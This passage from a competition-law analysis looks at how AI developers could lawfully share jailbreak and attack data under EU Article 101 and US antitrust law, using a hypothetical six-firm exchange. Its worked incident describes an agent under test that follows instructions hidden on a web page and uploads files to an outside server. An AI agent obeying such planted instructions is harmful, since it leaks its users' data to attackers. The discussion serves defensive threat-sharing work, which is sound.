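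Another expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, so developers would find it hard to defend a joint slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. The case is much less of a problem for sharing jailbreak warnings, because developers can exchange them and still compete.

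The same expert preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily when technology changes. That is a fair objection to a law with six fixed categories of AI risk. But agencies can also withdraw guidance before they have a replacement. Companies were still waiting for one a year and a half after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

### Why an American exemption would not apply in the EU

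An American exemption would not affect Article 101, because Congress can exempt companies only from American law. The Senate bill refers to federal antitrust law and state laws that don't conflict with it. Article 101 can still apply to an exchange between two developers in California.

In *Wood Pulp*, the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from American producers, who pointed out that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted export cartels from US antitrust law. The Court saw no conflict between US and EU law, because the Act allowed such cartels but didn't require them, and the producers could have obeyed both by not colluding. The Senate bill also permits cooperation without requiring it, so AI developers would get the same answer.

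Suppose three developers find that their next models could help an amateur make a nerve agent. They notify the Justice Department and agree to postpone all three launches by 60 days. If the bill were law, they would have a good defence in an American court. In the EU, the Commission could treat their agreement on when to release competing products as a restriction by object. If it did, they would have to justify the delay under Article 101(3).

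The same difference affects simple information exchanges. A developer might tell its rivals that a vulnerable model will launch on 3 March, so that they can test for the flaw before then. The Senate bill could protect that message if the date served only a security purpose. A European authority would still ask whether the rivals needed the date. Sending the message only to the rivals' American offices wouldn't solve the problem, because a model usually launches in both markets at about the same time.

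The records that the bill would require could still be useful in Europe. If a developer had documented why it sent each item, who read it and how the recipient kept it away from product staff, it could show the Commission those documents as evidence of a security purpose, though the Commission would weigh them under its own rules. The Commission could also obtain the American notice by requiring the companies to hand over their copies.

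## A threat-data exchange designed and tested under Article 101

Developers that want to start exchanging threat data now have to design the exchange and assess it themselves. The exchange below is hypothetical, as are its six founders, developers A to F. Like the real market leaders, they are few and together hold a large share of the market.

### Three channels

The exchange has separate channels for attackers' network addresses, accounts of failed tests and quarterly attack counts because they carry different legal risks.

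Live indicators go from one developer's security system to the others within seconds. The sender fills in a fixed form:

- the indicator itself, such as an address, a file hash or the wording of a jailbreak
- the type of attack, chosen from a list
- when the sender first and last saw it
- how confident the sender is that it is hostile (high, medium or low)
- a handling label and an expiry date

The form has no comment box. In paragraph 389 of the Guidelines, the European Commission warns that exchanging even readily available information may restrict competition if competitors attach comments that signal what joint action they would like. An independent trustee runs a relay that removes the sender's name and forwards the form. Recipients can send questions back through the relay without learning who sent the warning.

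Developers can report a jailbreak through this channel only if it works on a model already on sale. They can report accounts suspected of distillation only if there is evidence of false identities. In that case, the form includes technical traces, such as hashed payment details, but no company name.

Participants send incident reports only to the trustee, which works under a written mandate. Its engineers turn each report into a short lesson, remove anything that could identify the source, and send the lesson to every participant at the same time. They also publish the lesson once attackers can no longer exploit the fault.

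For the statistics, the trustee collects each developer's count of detected attacks every quarter. It publishes the total nine months after the quarter ends, but only if at least five developers contributed and none supplied more than 25%. If six developers reported 24, 22, 18, 15, 12 and 9 attacks, the trustee would publish the total of 100. If they reported 45, 20, 15, 10, 6 and 4, the largest count would exceed the 25% limit, and the trustee would publish only a broad range, such as 50 to 150. That limit is strict for a group of six, because a developer exceeds it by detecting just over one and a half times the group's average. The nine-month delay is based on the assumption that developers change prices every three months, so a real exchange would first have to measure how often they do.

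No channel may carry any of the following:

- prices, discounts or costs
- customers' names or the number of users
- names, launch dates, abilities or test scores of unreleased models
- plans to buy or build computing capacity
- testing budgets and hours
- safeguards that a developer plans to introduce
- how a developer has responded, or will respond, to a warning

The trustee may learn what an unreleased model can do if it needs to know this to understand an incident, but it may not pass the information on. The only dates the rules allow developers to share are those on which it will be safe to publish a flaw that affects several of them.

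Any developer that meets published security requirements can use the exchange, whether or not it belongs to the founders' trade association. The arrangement lapses after two years unless an independent reviewer finds that developers still need it.

### One incident on an unreleased model

Suppose developer A is testing an agent that it plans to launch in May. On 2 March the agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, follows them, and uploads test files to an outside server. It can do this because some widely used test software allows uploads by default.

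| When | Who | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9:10 | A's test engineers | The whole incident, including what the agent can do | – |
| 2 March, 9:30 | The trustee's relay staff | A's name, the page's address, the hidden text and the server's address | That A was testing a new model |
| 2 March, 9:31 | Security teams at B to F and at smaller participants | The two addresses, the hidden text and the type of attack | A's name and what happened at A |
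| 4 March | Two engineers at the trustee | A's full report, including the agent's permissions and the faulty setting | Barred subjects, unless A includes them by mistake |
| 5 March | The makers of the test software | The faulty setting | Who found it |
| 11 March | Test engineers at all participants | The lesson | A's name, the model and its abilities |
| 31 December | The public | The total number of attacks in the first quarter | Any single developer's count |

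The lesson might be two sentences long: "An agent under test followed instructions hidden on a web page and uploaded files. Check whether your test software allows uploads by default, and search your logs for uploads to unfamiliar addresses."

B finds the page in its own records on 2 March and blocks it, while C decides only to watch for further visits. Neither tells the other. When the lesson arrives nine days later, D discovers it has been running tests with the same setting since January.

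Suppose also that A's engineer forgets the rules and writes in the report that the launch will slip to June. The trustee sends A a written objection and deletes the sentence, so A's rivals don't learn about the delay.

The design has weaknesses. For nine days the other developers could block this attacker but didn't know about the setting, so the same trick would have worked from another page. They may also connect the warning of 2 March with the lesson of 11 March, and if the press has reported that A is about to release an agent, they may guess that both came from A. The words "under test" don't prove that the model is unreleased, because developers also test models that are already on sale. With so few developers, though, the trustee can make guessing harder but can't prevent it.

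### Testing for sensitivity

The European Commission ends chapter 6 with a flowchart for firms assessing an exchange themselves. Its opening questions include whether the firms compete, as these six do, and whether the information is commercially sensitive. The Commission notes that information that isn't sensitive now could become sensitive later, so the developers should review the form regularly.

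Most live indicators would pass the Article 101 test. The two addresses and the hidden text reveal nothing about what A will sell or when. It also helps that B and C each checked the page by their own methods and reached different decisions. A jailbreak reveals slightly more, but the relay hides who sent it.

A's full incident report is sensitive, but no competitor reads it. The lesson is probably not sensitive, since it describes a fault in software that several developers use. It would become sensitive if the trustee added that the agent had worked for nine hours without help.

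Developers seem especially cautious about unreleased models. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited a 2025 joint safety evaluation to models they had already released. It cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased systems. Commercial secrecy could also explain why the two companies left those systems out.

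The statistics are harder to classify. They are too old to help much in predicting what any developer will do next, but because there are only six large contributors, the developers can't assume that the total is harmless.

### Testing for a restriction by object

The best official comparison for live indicators is the European Commission's example of social media platforms that share a counterfeiter's details. The brand owner asks them to share these so that the seller can't simply move to another platform. The exchange does not restrict competition by object, because its aim is to prevent counterfeit sales. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission lists similar sharing between online marketplaces as a benefit to consumers.

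An attacker blocked by developer A can likewise move to developer B. The comparison is weaker for distillation, because a distiller may well compete with the developers, while counterfeiters don't compete with the platforms.

A better comparison for incident reports is the example of medical producers that pool supply data through a consultant. Some of their data is far more sensitive than the lesson from A's test, but the Commission says the arrangement "in principle" doesn't restrict competition by object, because it has a pro-competitive purpose. That conclusion still depends on the legal and economic context.

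The developers would also need evidence that the exchange works. Suppose recipients confidentially tell the trustee that 120 of the 1,000 warnings they received in a year matched an attack on their systems, and that they had already detected 80 of those attacks. The developers could then show that the exchange revealed 40 attacks that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The statistics are meant to help developers and customers see which kinds of attack are growing. Rivals can't learn from them what any developer will do next, so sharing them is unlikely to be a restriction by object.

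### Testing for harmful effects

Neither example establishes what effects the exchange would have. In the counterfeit case, the European Commission says that sharing doesn't disadvantage firms that aren't directly affected by the counterfeiting, because stopping counterfeit sales makes no difference to them. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI developers, because a start-up outside the exchange may face the same attackers as the six founders. The Commission also observes that automated real-time exchange gives firms the greatest competitive advantage, and the live channel shares data this way.

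In the medical example, the Commission says that opening the arrangement to every manufacturer of the product, including those outside the trade association, could ease the concern about foreclosure. The illustrative exchange copies this openness but adds security requirements, because a leaked jailbreak can do more immediate harm than a leaked stock figure.

The other safeguards in the medical example mostly apply to a threat-data exchange too. The producers don't discuss prices, they document what they exchange, and they share additional sensitive information only if the project can't work without it.

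The trustee does the consultant's job, but it returns lessons from individual incidents instead of aggregated data, so a carelessly edited lesson could reveal more than an aggregate figure would. The two-year limit replaces the end of the shortage as the end point, and the developers must show periodically that they still need the exchange.

As for collusion, the live indicators and the lessons help rivals learn about attackers and faults but add very little to what they know about one another. The Commission considers an exchange less likely to have restrictive effects on competition if it adds little to market transparency.

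The statistics could be more of a problem. In another of the Commission's examples, three firms with a combined market share of 80% exchange their individual costs to compare their performance. The Commission considers this likely to help them collude, and says even aggregated data could. Counts of old attacks are much less useful for collusion than costs, and the market for AI models is far from stable. But the example is a good reason to keep the statistics simple and never to add averages for testing time or refusal rates.

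### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

If an authority found that the exchange restricted competition anyway, the developers would have to prove that it met all four conditions.

The developers could probably show a real improvement. The 40 additional attacks in the trustee's records would be direct evidence of the live indicators' benefit, and D could confirm that a lesson had led it to correct its test software. The statistics would be harder to defend, because it is hard to show that an old total prevented an attack.

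Indispensability would be the hardest requirement to meet. Under paragraph 426, the developers must prove that they chose the least restrictive means of achieving the benefit and that they exchange only the information needed to achieve it. Live indicators should meet this test, because recipients can't block an attack with old or aggregated data. Sharing a lesson privately is easy to justify while attackers can still exploit the fault, but after that, publishing it would work just as well. The exchange therefore publishes lessons as soon as it safely can. For the statistics, a broad range might be nearly as useful as an exact total, which suggests that the exact total isn't indispensable.

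Customers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. If B blocks a page that makes agents leak files, B's business customers benefit directly. It is harder to count the benefit of blocking a jailbreak that helps somebody grow a pathogen, because many of the people it protects aren't customers. Chapter 9 of the Guidelines, on sustainability agreements, offers a possible argument. It lets firms count benefits to a wider group if their customers substantially overlap with that group, but they can count only the part that reaches those customers. Developers with hundreds of millions of users could argue that almost any public disaster would affect many of them. It is uncertain whether the Commission would apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Under paragraph 427, benefits are also more likely to reach customers when the firms have little market power, so market leaders may find this condition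 harder to meet.

The exchange should satisfy the last condition, because it doesn't let the developers eliminate competition. They still set their own prices, build their own models and choose their own safeguards, and smaller developers receive the same warnings. The argument would fail if the founders closed the exchange to other developers or used it to agree on how to respond to the warnings.

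### Where an exchange becomes an agreement on conduct

The European Commission illustrates the boundary with a trade association meeting held while the industry's supply costs are publicly known to be rising. Competitors may mention the rise, but they must not discuss how they will react, because each has to decide that independently. Similarly, B can warn that a new jailbreak is circulating, but it shouldn't add that it will refuse all biology questions from Monday.

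| Decision | Who makes it | Likely treatment under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Block an attacker's server | Each developer alone | Lawful, even if all six happen to block it |
| Close a particular customer's accounts | The developers together | Probably a boycott, and so a restriction by object |
| Adopt the same safeguard | The developers together | Depends on whether the safeguard is an open, optional standard |
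| Delay a release | The developers together | Probably a restriction by object |

If all six developers receive good evidence about the same server, they may all block it within the hour without having agreed to anything. Shared software could make such independent decisions harder to distinguish from an agreement. The European Commission says that a competitor that enters a pricing rule in a shared algorithmic tool is likely to fall under Article 101, even without an explicit agreement to align prices. A common rule that automatically closed every listed account could raise a similar problem. In the illustrative exchange, each developer therefore decides what its own software does with a warning.

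A joint decision to close a customer's accounts is much riskier, especially if the customer is building a rival model. The Commission lists anticompetitive actions against other competitors among the forms of coordination that may amount to a cartel. The developers would also struggle to show that the joint decision was indispensable, because each could review the evidence and close the accounts on its own.

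The legality of a common safeguard is less clear. Chapter 7 of the Guidelines says that technical standards can improve quality and safety, but warns that detailed specifications can limit innovation by excluding other technologies. A standard normally causes no competition problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, firms are free to ignore it, and access is on fair terms. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust experts thought that a standard-setting organisation might address AI safety within current American law.

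It would probably be lawful for the six to publish an optional standard for keeping an agent's logs where the agent can't change them. But if they privately agreed that each would use one particular filter and nothing stricter, they would be limiting competition on safety, as the carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

Joint delays can grow out of incident sharing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead assesses three versions under American law:

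- If each developer decides alone whether to pause, there is little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is more defensible than a direct agreement, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work.
- If the developers formally agree to pause, a court might condemn the agreement without examining their reasons.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. The same applies in the EU, where the developers couldn't avoid Article 101 by leaving out the contract, because it also covers concerted practices. The auditor version should worry anyone designing an incident channel, because a trustee that can tell all six developers to pause does more than pass on information. In the illustrative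 exchange, the trustee can therefore advise them to check a setting but can't recommend that they postpone a launch.

Some joint delays would be short and well-intentioned. Just Security notes that a US executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. Several developers might be willing to allow more time but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone. An agreement on 60 days would carry the same risk as any other joint delay, but each developer could offer 60 days independently, or a legislature could require it of all developers. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at defined danger thresholds the cleanest solution to the problem of pauses, but also the least likely in the near term.

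### Grading the channels

No authority has assessed an exchange like this one, so the grades are judgments. "Clearly lawful" means the developers could probably rely on the Guidelines without Article 101(3). "Defensible" means they would have good arguments, but the result would depend on how they ran the channel. "Doubtful" means a careful lawyer would probably want a guidance letter first.

| Channel | Grade | Main reason | What would make it riskier |
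|---|---|---|---|
| Live indicators: attackers' addresses, malware and hidden text | Clearly lawful | They describe outsiders and closely resemble the counterfeit example | Comments, or a closed membership |
| Live indicators: jailbreaks | Defensible | They reveal a weakness, but in a model that rivals can test themselves | Success rates or planned fixes |
| Live indicators: suspected distillation accounts | Doubtful | The suspect may be a competitor, and blocking it may benefit the developers commercially | Real company names, or a common rule on closing accounts |
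| Incident reports | Defensible | Rivals see only an edited lesson | Details that identify the source or a future model |
| Statistics | Defensible | They are old, combined and public, but come from very few firms | Monthly figures or averages for testing effort |

Suspected distillation gets the lowest grade even though the channel accepts only accounts that show evidence of a false identity. That rule makes the activity look more like fraud and less like ordinary competition, but it doesn't change who gains if the suspicion is wrong. The six could start the exchange without these accounts and ask the Commission about them separately.

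The grade for incident reports depends heavily on the trustee. It would fall to doubtful if A sent the full report directly to B's product team, and further if the report included the launch date.

### Comparison with the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's arrangement overlaps with this design, but outsiders can't assess it in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of its implementation and use were unclear, and Felstead noted that very few were public. The Forum has published more since then, but little about how companies pass reports to one another.

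Meserole describes the arrangement as a voluntary "side agreement" to which all members are parties. The Forum sorts information by subject, while the illustrative exchange sorts it by urgency and commercial sensitivity. The Forum puts a network address and a description of a future model's capabilities in different categories, but it is unclear whether they also go to different people or pass through different checks.

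The Forum goes further than the illustration by listing nine permitted uses of shared information. The illustration's three channels mainly control what recipients receive. A real exchange should have both kinds of rule, because with the channels alone, B could still use an incident lesson in its sales material.

The illustrative exchange differs most from the Forum's published description in how it treats capabilities of concern. It bars developers from telling rivals what an unreleased model can do, which the Forum's description doesn't exclude. The trustee could suggest a general test, such as checking whether agents can copy themselves to another server, without saying that any developer's model had passed it. Even that suggestion could hint at a rival's progress, so it would be defensible at best.

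The Frontier Model Forum said in slides prepared for a May 2026 workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The illustrative exchange also keeps voluntary sharing separate from official reporting. Whether A must tell the AI Office about its agent depends on what the agent did, not on whether A sent the report to the trustee.

Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, the Forum, but his argument is reasonable because the Forum already has working procedures and the cooperation of six large developers. It could hire an independent trustee for incident reports and let non-members receive live indicators.

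It could also publish its blank reporting form and its list of barred subjects, and disclose whether recipients learn who sent a report. This would let competition lawyers assess how the exchange works without helping attackers.
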